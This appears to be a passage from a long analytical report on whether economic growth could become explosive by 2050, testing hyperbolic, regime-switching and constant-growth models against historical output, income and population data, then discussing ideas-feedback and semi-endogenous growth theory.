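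The anchored version also has a weakness. It allows for the fact that growth has drifted far from the rate that the level of output is supposed to determine, but then assumes that growth will follow the rule from now on.

A forecaster can avoid this by dropping the curve and using only the record of how growth changed from one doubling of output to the next. This approach suits what Davidson calls the "ignorance story", the view that growth has risen before for reasons nobody fully understands and might do so again. If we interpolate between the dates in Roodman's series and count from $1.6 billion, world output doubled for the fifteenth time in about 2010. The first doubling took about 6,000 years, and the last eight took 286, 126, 56, 33, 34, 15, 19 and 21 years.

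On average, the growth rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 from one doubling of output to the next, which corresponds to a b of nearly 0.6, close to Roodman's estimate. If output doubles once more at 3% a year and growth then multiplies by 1.5 at every doubling, growth passes 30% in about 2089. A more careful forecast would draw the multipliers at random from the historical list, giving a range of dates instead of one.

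The forecaster then chooses explicitly how far to discount old data. Over the four most recent steps, beginning with the doubling that ended around 1921, the average multiplier is only about 1.12. A forecaster who used only those steps would predict that growth reaches 30% in the early twenty-third century. The two latest multipliers are below one because each of the last two doublings took longer than the one before.

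### The same model applied to income per person

Frontier income per person is a harder test, which Roodman ran with French GDP per capita. He chose France because its estimates are good from 1280 onward and because the region was fairly close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. The estimated exponent was 0.945, with a standard error of 0.26, and the median date of infinity was 2065, with a standard error of 43 years. The series has only 21 observations, and Roodman copied the two earliest from his estimates for the world.

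The fitted model describes French history badly. When simulations start from the income level of 10,000 BCE, half reach infinite income by about 6700 BCE. The equation has only one variable, so it cannot represent how population growth absorbed the gains from better farming, and it has trouble producing thousands of years of flat income followed by a sudden rise. Roodman himself says the model suits total output better than income per person. People can reinvest output in machines, research or children, but they do not invest average income to produce more average income.

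The French fit also implies growth of about 3% a year in 2019, but French income per person grew by about 3.5% a year between 1950 and 1980, by 1.7% between 1980 and 2000, and by 0.7% between 2000 and 2019. Starting from 0.7%, with an exponent of 0.945, growth would reach 30% a year in about 2170.

For the frontier as a whole, it is more reasonable to combine the French exponent with 2% growth in 2026, which gives a date of 2075. A 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.43 to 1.46, so the date could fall anywhere from 2058 to 2134, all later than 2050.

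Another of Roodman's estimates, 1.70 for world income per person, is close to the exponent that 2050 requires. With 2% growth in 2026, it would put the 30% mark in about 2053. But the same fit gives a median date of 2028 for infinite income, with a standard error of five years, and implies that world income per person was growing at nearly 8% a year in 2019, when it actually grew by 1.8%. The exponent is high because average income rose suddenly after centuries in which it had hardly moved, and an equation in which growth can only accelerate smoothly needs extreme acceleration to match a sudden rise. This is the least believable of the fits, and its closeness to the required exponent is not a good reason to rely on it.

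### What an infinite forecast discredits

Every one of these curves must fail before it reaches infinity, and a forecaster has to judge how long before. A curve that has reached 30% growth hits infinity in 1/(0.30·b) years, which is about three years if b is 1 and six if b is 0.55. On Roodman's smooth curve through world output, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037, roughly seven times its 2019 level, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Someone could reject the second figure as absurd and still regard the first as possible.

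The absurd prediction of infinite output comes partly from the mathematics. The equation assumes that the economy reinvests its output continuously and that each improvement spreads around the world at once, but real inventions take time to adopt. If growth proceeds in steps of any fixed length, output becomes enormous but never infinite, because each step multiplies one finite number by another. Roodman points out that the continuous approximation might be accurate enough when growth is 1% a year but fail when it is 1% an hour.

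In other formulas, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. The demographer Ronald Lee proposed a model of population and technology in which growth rates depend on the logarithm of the level. With a single variable, this makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. By Davidson's dating, world growth first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE and 0.3% in 1400, and the next tenfold rise took only about five centuries. If growth rates rise exponentially at the pace of that second step, the next tenfold rise also takes about five centuries, whereas under a hyperbolic curve it arrives within decades. The interval shortened from more than six thousand years to about five hundred, which favours the hyperbolic curve, but there are only two intervals, and the first rests on the poorest data in the series.

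Acceleration can also end in collapse. Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs that explodes after long near-stagnation, then added natural resources that slowly renew themselves but that production uses up. The slow growth of resources brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausted them and output fell to zero. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly because people in the model never change their behaviour as resources run out. The simulation does show that a model can reproduce a long acceleration without predicting infinite output, so the fact that simpler versions predict it is no reason to dismiss accelerating growth in general.

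Still, explaining away the infinity doesn't make forecasts for the years before it any more reliable. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard such infinities as signs of an approaching change of regime. That change can come before growth is extreme. Von Foerster's population curve also fit the past well and led to infinity, but it failed while growth was still modest. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after he and his colleagues published their forecast, and the rate has since halved.

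## Testing the curves against the past

Von Foerster's curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. That is five weeks away as of early October 2026, but the forecast can already be judged. A backtest fits a model only to data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what followed. Von Foerster and his colleagues published their curve in 1960, so they could not have seen the later data it is tested against.

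Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, went back to the forecast with population figures up to 2023. The date, he notes, was von Foerster's birthday. The original formula was approximately

N = 180 billion / (2026.87 − t)

where N is the number of people and t the year. For the middle of 2000 it gives 6.8 billion, about 12% more than the actual 6.1 billion. For the middle of 2023 it gives 53 billion, when about 8.06 billion people were alive. Anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the forecast fairly good after forty years. The growth rate shows the failure much earlier. The formula requires growth of 1/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is 3.8% in 2000, but actual growth had been falling since its peak of 2.1% in 1968. Population at any date reflects all the growth before it, so it responds slowly when growth changes.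 Tests of accelerating growth should use growth rates wherever they can.

Yakovenko found that a hyperbola still fits the years from 1700 to 2000 well, with infinity in 2030. It doesn't fit what came before or after. Until about 1700 population followed a much slower accelerating curve, which would not have reached infinity until 3130. Around 1693 the yearly increase quadrupled. After 2000 population fell below the newer curve as well, so he replaced the infinity with a peak:

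N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

This gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The formula is symmetric around 2030, so it places the peak in the year previously projected for infinite population, whatever the data after 2000 look like. A curve can therefore fit three centuries of data closely even when its forecast comes from the choice of formula. The formula also implies population growth of only about 0.3% in 2026, whereas Roodman put the rate at about half its 1968 peak in 2020.

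### Assumptions built into the rival curves

The simplest alternative to hyperbolic growth is constant growth with fluctuations. Growth per person in year t is

g_t = μ + u_t

where μ is a fixed long-run rate and u_t is a disturbance that averages zero over long periods. Growth can stay above or below μ for decades, but it always tends to return. Davidson describes two models of this kind. One, by Peter Christensen and colleagues, extends world income per person since 1900. The other, by Ulrich Müller and colleagues, follows many countries at once and lets poorer ones approach the frontier. Both forecast average growth of about 2% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Growth of 30% would lie more than 25 standard deviations above the mean, so the models treat it as practically impossible.

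That near-zero probability comes from the equation. Davidson points out that the model would return a constant μ even if growth had accelerated in the data, because it has no term for acceleration. He suggests adding one, and suspects that data since 1900 would then favour slowing growth, with a small probability that growth is rising slightly.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into separate regimes, each with its own constant growth rate. In his preferred version, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. He combines the old economy x with the new economy y by the formula

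output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two parts are added together. A larger value makes the change of regime sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. The change to industry is so gradual that the industrial part does not overtake the older part until 2020.

Hanson's model fits two million years of output with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three, so we would expect it to fit more closely.

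To forecast the next regime, Hanson assumes that future jumps will be similar in size to past ones, which gives a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He estimates the date from how much output grew in earlier regimes before the next one took over, which gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. Measuring each regime's growth differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Two or three past transitions cannot support much precision, and two of the dates had passed before he revised the paper in 2000. A further version, Hanson (2000), presents the exercise as a way to see whether the long record could justify high stock prices.

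A third possibility is that growth at the frontier rose in a single wave, with the industrial revolution and what followed from it, and will fade as those gains run out. Davidson cites Robert Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* among the reasons to expect slower growth. He also reports a projection by the economist Kruse-Andersen that growth per person will average 0.45% a year to 2100. At that rate, income per person in 2050 would be about 11% above its 2026 level. This view assumes that no second wave is coming, which data from the first wave cannot establish. Even the timing of the decline is hard to estimate until growth has fallen for some time.

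### World output, one doubling at a time

The record of doublings in world output allows a simple test of constant against accelerating growth. At the end of each doubling, a constant-growth forecaster expects the next one to take as long. A forecaster who expects acceleration calculates the average factor by which the growth rate has risen per doubling so far, and assumes it will rise by that factor again. The table shows these forecasts, using only the doublings complete at each date.

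| Doubling ends in about | Forecast for the next, constant growth (years) | Forecast for the next, accelerating growth (years) | Actual (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 126 | 78 | 56 |
| 1888 | 56 | 33 | 33 |
| 1921 | 33 | 20 | 34 |
| 1955 | 34 | 21 | 15 |
| 1970 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| 1989 | 19 | 12 | 21 |

The accelerating rule and the constant-growth rule each come closer to the actual outcome in three tests. The accelerating rule is closer in the nineteenth century and again in 1955, just before the post-war boom, when a constant-growth forecast would have been far off. Constant growth is closer in the two most recent tests.

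A seventh test is nearly over. From 2010, the accelerating rule predicts that output will double in 14 years, by 2024. Output had grown by about 37% by 2019, so it would have needed to grow by nearly 8% a year after that to double on time, and actual growth was much slower. Three wins in a row is a small sample, but it comes from the best data and the period closest to the one we want to forecast.

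### Roodman's model and the receding date

Roodman ran a more demanding test on his own model. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths to the next observation, and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each would be independent of the last. Actual output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. The chance that three given observations in a row would all be above the 90th percentile is one in a thousand. Since 1990 the errors have gone the other way, with four observations in a row below the 30th percentile.

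These errors persist because the model treats each shock as unrelated to the last, even in a run of bad decades. Davidson notes that after two periods of unexpectedly fast growth, it still predicts normal growth in the third. Its range of forecasts is therefore too narrow as well as badly centred. Davidson suggests letting each shock carry over in part to the next period. The resulting model would lie between Roodman's and one that predicts growth will continue at its latest rate.

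Stopping the data at different years also moves the model's date for infinite output.

| Data up to | Forecast year of infinity | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2029 | – |
| 1950 | 2045 | 16 years later |
| 1960 | 2020 | 25 years earlier |
| 1970 | 2010 | 10 years earlier |
| 1980 | 2014 | 4 years later |
| 1990 | 2022 | 8 years later |
| 2000 | 2031 | 9 years later |
| 2010 | 2038 | 7 years later |
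| 2019 | 2047 | 9 years later |

Between 1970 and 2019, a span of 49 years, the forecast date moved 37 years later. When growth is flat, the date forecast by a hyperbolic curve moves a year later every year. Here it moved a little more slowly because output was still rising, and the model predicts faster growth for a larger economy.

In the table, however, data up to 1950 give 2045, almost the same date as data up to 2019. The post-war boom brought the date forward by 35 years and slower growth since then has pushed it back, so a defender of the model could fairly say that the slowdown has only undone the effect of the boom. But if growth continues near 3%, less than half the rate that the 2019 fit requires, the economy will fall further behind the curve each year and the predicted date will keep moving later.

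The hyperbola also fails when it starts from the observed growth rate. World output doubled in the 15 years to 1970, which is growth of about 4.7% a year. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, a forecaster starting from that rate in 1970 would have predicted 30% growth by about 2003 and infinite output by 2009. The anchored forecast of 30% growth in 2080 uses the same method from a slower starting rate. It is more believable than the original forecast of the early 2040s, but it relies on a method that would have failed if used in 1970.

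Much older data don't give a more stable answer. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, applies a similar rule to the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output. Based on growth between about 0 and 500 CE, output would become infinite sometime between 1700 and 2000. The date is about 2100 based on growth between 500 and 1000, and the late twentieth century based on growth between 1300 and 1950.

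### How the regime model has done

Hanson tested his growth regimes by fitting them only to data up to 1900. A version that adds four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it had industrial growth fully arriving in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the eventual doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data. He concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than dates.

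The years since 2000 provide a test that Hanson could not have influenced. His preferred estimates imply that world output would grow about 5% a year in 2000 and about 5.5% by 2020, for a 2.7-fold increase between 2000 and 2019. The four-exponential version, with its 15-year doubling time, implies an increase of about 2.4-fold. By Roodman's figures, output only doubled. Growth also slowed, whereas the preferred estimates implied that it would speed up. This doesn't rule out separate growth regimes, but Hanson's estimate of how fast the present one is growing looks much too high.

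### Income per person at the frontier

The hyperbola does worse on income per person. Davidson reports that French growth was slower than Roodman's model predicted at every observation after 1870. These overestimates begin a century before the slowdown in world output. France is an imperfect stand-in for the frontier, but its catch-up after 1945 should have made it grow faster than the frontier, so catch-up can't explain why the predictions were too high.

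British data allow a more even-handed test, though it uses estimates that no forecaster at the time had. In 1822 a constant-growth forecaster would have extended the previous century's 0.27% a year and predicted a 28% rise in income by 1913. Income actually rose by about 156%, so the forecast would have missed the one large change in the British record. An accelerating curve would have done no better, since growth had fallen after 1707 and the estimated exponent was negative. By 1913, just after the change, growth had nearly quadrupled and the exponent had risen to 2.1. Starting from 1.03% growth, a curve with that exponent reaches infinite income in 1959. A constant-growth forecast made in 1913 would also have been too low, but its error would have been much smaller.

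Assuming constant growth has predicted income in the United States very well. A forecaster in 1950 who extended the previous half-century's growth of 2.06% a year would have come within 7% of actual income 66 years later. A hyperbola with an exponent of only 0.5 that started from 2% growth in 1900 would have reached infinity in 2000.

Bad luck might have hidden some acceleration. A formal test can show how much, but the result depends on whether slumps and booms have permanent effects. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of five percentage points and the economy never makes up the income it loses in a bad year. The standard error is then 0.7 of a point for average growth over 50 years and one point for the difference between two half-centuries. The estimated difference between the American half-centuries is only 0.1 of a point. Even so, underlying growth could have doubled without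 a conventional test at the 5% level detecting it. A doubling implies an exponent of about 0.58.

If income instead returns to its old trend after a slump, the test becomes much more precise. With typical departures of 5% from the trend, the standard error of the difference falls to about a quarter of a point, and the test rejects exponents above about 0.2. The British trends that Crafts and Mills estimated depend just as much on whether the trend is allowed to drift.

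The choice matters little for 2050. If frontier growth is 2% in 2026, it reaches 30% in about 2106 with an exponent of 0.58 and around 2260 with an exponent of 0.2. Reaching 30% by 2050 would require an exponent of 1.94, far above both limits. American data since 1900 are therefore consistent with a mild acceleration hidden by chance, but they rule out a smooth curve steep enough to reach 30% by mid-century.

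Recent data strengthen the case against acceleration. As Davidson notes, in 1986 the economist Paul Romer could still point to several rich countries where growth per person had risen over the long run. French growth has fallen steeply since then. If it had started from its post-war rate of 3.5% a year in 1980 and accelerated according to Roodman's exponent for France, income would have become infinite by about 2010, even though the data used to estimate that exponent already include the slowdown. American growth has also slowed since 2000. These two slow decades show no sign of a renewed rise, though they do not prove that the wave is fading, since growth has stayed below its average for that long before.

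### Dropping the early data

To test how much the forecast of explosive world growth depends on ancient figures, Davidson removed them step by step. He used Roodman's model and his own, which adds random draws to the doubling method. His model divides history into periods in which output grows by 60%, and it gives more weight to recent changes in growth. The dates below are for the first year of explosive growth in total output.

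| Data start in | Roodman's model, median | Davidson's model, 10% chance by | Davidson's model, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2036 | 2093 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 | 2035 | 2090 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2038 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2037 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2037 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2043 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2059 | 2302 |

Roodman's model still gives a median date before 2100 when the data before 1300 are dropped, but not when all data before 1600 are dropped. Davidson warns that the model fits the series badly when it starts in 1300 or later, and that small changes in method can shift the resulting dates by several decades. The general direction is still clear, since only series that start in the year 1 or earlier put the model's median near 2050.

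The fit also depends on including the industrial revolution in the sample. Using only data from before 1600, Davidson obtained an exponent of 0.18 and a median date of 2951. Starting those data in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE raised the exponent to 0.50, so the early figures give little basis for a firm estimate. Using only data from after 1800, he obtained an exponent of 0.03. Growth appears to rise both before and after the industrial revolution, but too slowly to explode this century unless the model treats the revolution as part of one continuous acceleration.

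Davidson's own model is less sensitive to the starting date because it begins from recent growth, but it is sensitive to how heavily recent data are weighted. In his preferred version, an observation from 1940 counts 73% as much as one from 2000. If it counts only 22% as much, the median date moves from 2093 to 2274. Davidson rejects such steep discounts for long-range forecasts because the forecasts would then rest almost wholly on the last fifty years. That is reasonable for a forecast to 2100, but someone forecasting the next 24 years has more reason to rely on that period.

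The 10% dates are also somewhat suspect. To reach explosive growth by the mid-2030s, a simulated economy has to speed up soon after the projection begins in 2019. World growth has not sped up, so a forecaster starting the same model in 2026 would have to discard those paths. The early paths that remain need several large increases in a row.

A series that starts in 1650 falls between the last two rows of the table. For total output, that suggests a median date for explosive growth in the twenty-second century or later, with some chance of a much earlier date if large increases in growth happen to cluster. The case for explosive growth in income per person at the frontier is weaker still, because its growth rate has barely changed since 1900, while that of total output rose during the post-war boom. Starting in 1650 removes most of the data that make explosive growth look close and keeps the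 industrial revolution as the main evidence that growth can rise.

### What a long pause can exclude

Davidson replies that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out a later increase. The British record supports him, since growth per person stayed low for 115 years after 1707, about as long as the present steady period, and then nearly quadrupled. A forecaster in 1820 who took those years as proof that growth would not change would have been wrong within a few years. Davidson adds that anyone who explains past growth as a series of sudden steps must still explain why there will be no more of them, and that being unable to imagine the next step is a poor reason to rule it out.

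The strength of this reply depends on which curve it is used to defend. A hyperbola predicts that growth should have risen during the pause, so each decade of flat growth counts against it. In Hanson's regime model, growth is steady between transitions, so a pause is almost no evidence for or against a coming jump. The model is therefore easier to reconcile with the twentieth century, but only because it predicted so little about it.

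Since 1663, growth per person at the frontier has perhaps twice risen to a lastingly higher rate, in 1822 and around 1880. The second rise partly reflects the lead passing to the United States. If such rises arrive at random, two in 363 years imply roughly a one-in-eight chance of another in the next 24. The larger of the two multiplied growth by 3.8, which would take today's 2% to between 7% and 8%. Reaching 30% by 2050 would take two rises of that size in quick succession, or a single jump larger than any in the frontier record since 1650. Hanson's jumps are large enough, but he takes their size from the growth of world output since the Stone Age, most of which came from population growth.

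## Why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating

A forecaster can't tell from a curve fitted to past growth whether the process behind it is still running. Suppose growth rose because extra output fed extra people, some of whom made discoveries that raised output again. The rise should then end when richer people stop having larger families, and it could resume if something else took the place of those extra people. Now suppose growth rose because Britain learned to run machines on coal. The rise then ended once coal and its successors had spread through the economy, and a larger population would not bring it back. Either cause could have produced the same GDP figures, but they imply different forecasts for 2050.

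### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The loop depends on ideas being what economists call non-rival. Unlike a loaf of bread, which only one person can eat, a crop rotation can be used by any number of farmers at once. Inventing the rotation takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers adopt it or a million, so a larger population gets more out of each idea. It also contains more potential inventors.

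Non-rival ideas lead to increasing returns, meaning that doubling all inputs, including ideas, more than doubles output. A country with twice the land, workers and tools could double its harvest by copying its existing farms. If its farmers also knew better methods, the harvest would more than double. But when land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. The loop accelerates only if the gain from ideas outweighs this effect.

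Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the loop into a few equations. Let P be population, A the level of technology, and α the percentage by which income per person falls when population rises by 1% on the same land. Income per person is then

y = A / P^α

Kremer adds the assumption, due to Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version population adjusts at once, so income never moves and population grows 1/α times as fast as technology. If α is one third, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting 3% more people. Kremer also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something however many others there are, so technology grows at the rate δ·P, where δ is research productivity per person. Together these assumptions give

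growth rate of P = (δ/α)·P

This is the hyperbolic rule with an exponent of one.

The equations also show why the loop fits total output much better than output per person. In the simple version, income per person doesn't grow, so all the acceleration is in population and therefore in total output. In Kremer's fuller version, population responds slowly, so technology stays slightly ahead of it and income rises gradually, until technology improves too fast for any population growth to offset. With α at one third, even the 2.1% peak in world population growth could offset technology growth of only 0.7% a year. This produces the long flat stretch and quick rise in income that Roodman's one-variable model fit poorly.

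Western Europe went through this change gradually. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1999) reports that total output there grew 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.6% between 1700 and 1820, and that population growth accounted for two thirds of that growth in both periods. Its share fell to 40% between 1820 and 1870 and to 20% between 1929 and 1990. With total output growing at the same rate, a fall from two thirds to one fifth multiplies growth per person by 2.4. That gain can't be repeated, because once population growth accounts for only a fifth of output growth, ending population growth altogether would raise growth per person by at most a quarter, even if total output kept growing at the same rate.

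### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer also used a test that did not depend on one long series of world population. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster. The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, when European voyages were restoring contact, and the densities his model predicts when he sets research productivity to fit the Old World's density.

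| Region | Land, million km² | Population | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, while Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited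 regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

Those odds treat every ordering as equally likely, which overstates the evidence. A larger landmass has more climates and more plants and animals worth domesticating, so the same ranking could appear even if the number of inventors made no difference. The ranking by density is less clear than the ranking by technology, because the range for Tasmania extends both below and above the figure for mainland Australia. Tasmanians also lost the ability to make bone tools, whereas technology in the simple model only improves.

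The numerical fit is poor too. The model's predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure, and the model requires research productivity about six times as high as Kremer's own estimate from world population growth. He shows that other reasonable assumptions narrow both gaps. Starting with 10 million people instead of 4 million, and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometre. A model this sensitive to its starting point can't establish that progress is proportional to population. The five regions are decent evidence that very small, isolated populations advance slowly, but they can't be used to estimate how strongly growth should have accelerated after 1650.

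### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The loop works only if people have more surviving children as they get richer, and eventually this stopped being true. Birth rates peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. Births per 1,000 English women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. This fall in birth rates as countries grow richer is the main part of the demographic transition. Death rates had fallen earlier, so population growth sped up before it slowed.

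Galor and Weil attribute the change to technological progress. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, that knowledge goes out of date and schooling becomes worth paying for. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. At first, faster progress also raises population growth because families have more money for children. Later, the incentive to educate children outweighs the effect of higher income, and population growth falls. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906.

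In this account, education gives growth per person a second boost, because educated children are more likely to improve technology. But this boost is also limited, since another fourfold increase in schooling would keep people in class for 36 years.

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the economist Charles Jones gives a different reason for smaller families. Raising children takes time, and parents with higher wages give up more income to do it. When very poor parents earn more, they still have more children, because they can finally afford more than bare necessities. For richer parents, the lost income matters more. His simulated economy has thousands of years of nearly flat income, followed by a rapid rise and then a fall in population growth. But population growth peaks in 2025, almost sixty years too late, and population levels off above 25 billion, even after he adjusts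 the simulation to reproduce world population exactly up to the twentieth century.

The forecast depends little on why families became smaller, though historians and economists may disagree about the reason. Under either explanation, extra output stopped increasing the population, so the cause of the earlier acceleration is gone.

### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

Smaller families do not fully explain why growth stopped accelerating. World population still rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 5.3 billion in 1990. In the simple version of Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so it should have more than tripled over that period, but growth per person in the leading economies hardly changed.

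Charles Jones had already proposed a more general research equation, which Kremer adopts in the fuller version of his model:

growth rate of A = δ·R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Here R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated research. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. A fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate if φ is one, but if φ is below one, each 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

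With φ above one, technology would accelerate even if the number of researchers never changed. Kremer found that a φ of about four could match the history of population even if population had no effect on discovery. He rejected that value because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and with φ at four, that doubling would have made technology's growth rate eight times as high.

If φ is below one, technology can grow steadily only when the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom. With the number of researchers growing at a rate n, this means λ·n = (1−φ) × the growth rate of A, or

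growth rate of A = λ·n / (1−φ)

Semi-endogenous growth models assume that ideas get harder to find. Their central result is that technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers. Where land is a small part of the economy, this also holds for income per person, which grows at about the same rate as technology. Doubling the number of researchers once speeds up discovery for a while, but growth then drifts back to its old rate at a higher level of income.

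The same research equation can produce both the old acceleration and the modern steady growth. Growth accelerates while output determines population, and becomes steady once population grows at a constant rate that does not depend on output. Kremer took 2% growth in technology and 1% growth in population as typical of modern rich economies, and required population growth to have been proportional to population in the past. With α at one third, both conditions hold if φ is 0.4 and the exponent on researchers is 1.2. An exponent above one means that each person does more research when there are more people, perhaps because they can specialise.

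Direct studies of research also suggest that φ is below one. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues compared research effort with the resulting improvements in areas such as computer chips, farming and medicine. They found that effort rose substantially while the improvement per researcher fell. Ideas may be harder to find, or larger research teams may duplicate more of each other's work, and the comparison doesn't settle which. Either way, holding the number of researchers constant would slow growth.

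For example, if λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, as in Charles Jones's main simulations, technology grows one and a half times as fast as the number of researchers in the long run. Growth of 2% per person then requires the number of researchers to rise by 1.33% a year. The table shows what happens, and how quickly, if that rate changes in 2026.

| Growth in researchers, % a year | Growth per person in 2050, % | In 2100, % | In the long run, % | Income in 2050 (2026 = 1) |
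|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.54 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.51 |

With a constant number of researchers, income rises without limit, but ever more slowly. If their number shrinks by 0.5% a year, the total amount of future research is finite, and income approaches a ceiling about 13 times its 2026 level. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones likewise concluded that knowledge and living standards stagnate when population keeps shrinking. By 2050, however, income even in the last row is only about 7% lower than it would be with steady growth.

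Research may have expanded faster than population growth suggests, because the share of people who do research has risen. This has helped support economic growth, but the share cannot rise forever, so today's 2% growth per person may be above the rate that population growth alone can sustain.

With the same equation and values, raising growth per person from 2% to an explosive 30% by 2050 would require the number of researchers to grow at a constant rate of about 27% a year, multiplying it more than 300 times. No change in birth rates could do that in 24 years. Restarting the acceleration this way would take something that can stand in for researchers and multiply much faster than people, as some expect AI to do.

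### A single change instead of a loop

The ideas feedback is much better at explaining why growth rose over millennia than why British income turned upward in 1822. In Charles Jones's simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between the late Stone Age and the twentieth century. Larger population accounts for a factor of 108, help from earlier discoveries for about 4, and better institutions for 245. By institutions he means arrangements such as patents, prizes and secure property that let inventors profit from their work. Without the improvement in institutions that he places in the twentieth century, the simulated rapid rise in income comes more than 300 years later.

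Jones inferred the factor of 245 from population data rather than by measuring laws or patents. He assumes that inventors receive 5% of output in the twentieth century, then chooses the share in each earlier period that makes the model reproduce world population. He therefore attributes to institutions whatever the loop does not explain. The working paper version of *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* called the larger reward for inventors the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth, and the published abstract (2001) added "arguably".

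Other explanations rely on a change in methods. *Understanding growth in Europe 1700 1870* (2009) describes a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in which people at first use only a technology that needs a lot of land and whose productivity rises 3.2% every 35 years (0.09% a year). A second technology needs no land and improves by 52% every 35 years (1.2% a year), but it starts out too unproductive to be worth using. Eventually people adopt it, and growth rises to a new rate. The model shows how growth can jump without a sudden invention, but it can't explain where the faster rate came from, because Hansen and Prescott assume that rate at the outset.

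Energy offers a more concrete explanation. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade raised English wages while coal remained cheap, which made it unusually profitable to replace workers with machines. Coal did little for growth before the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain the faster population growth of 1500–1800, but its timing fits the upturn in British income per person much better. Organised scientific research is another possible cause, though it too became important only after growth had begun to rise.

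Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) made the most detailed case against a smooth acceleration from early farming to the twentieth century. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000–400 BCE to what he describes as a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Among the archaeological estimates he examined, the better-grounded series, if anything, fit a hyperbola poorly. When he fitted the growth rule to population data ending in 1700, his interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both constant growth and considerable acceleration.

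The early data are weak evidence that growth accelerated. In Kremer's main series, population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.075% a year from then until 1700. This doubling is most of the evidence for acceleration before the industrial revolution, and it depends on the estimate that 170 million people were alive in the year 1. If there were 294 million, growth was 0.043% a year in both periods. Another set of estimates, in Kremer's appendix, puts the number at 300 million.

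Garfinkel also objects that farming and industrial societies differed in too many ways for one equation to cover both. Before industrialization, almost everyone farmed, energy came from plants and muscle, and people and messages moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. Population growth often came from clearing land or spreading known crops, with little invention. After 1500, maize and potatoes from the Americas gave Old World populations a one-time boost.

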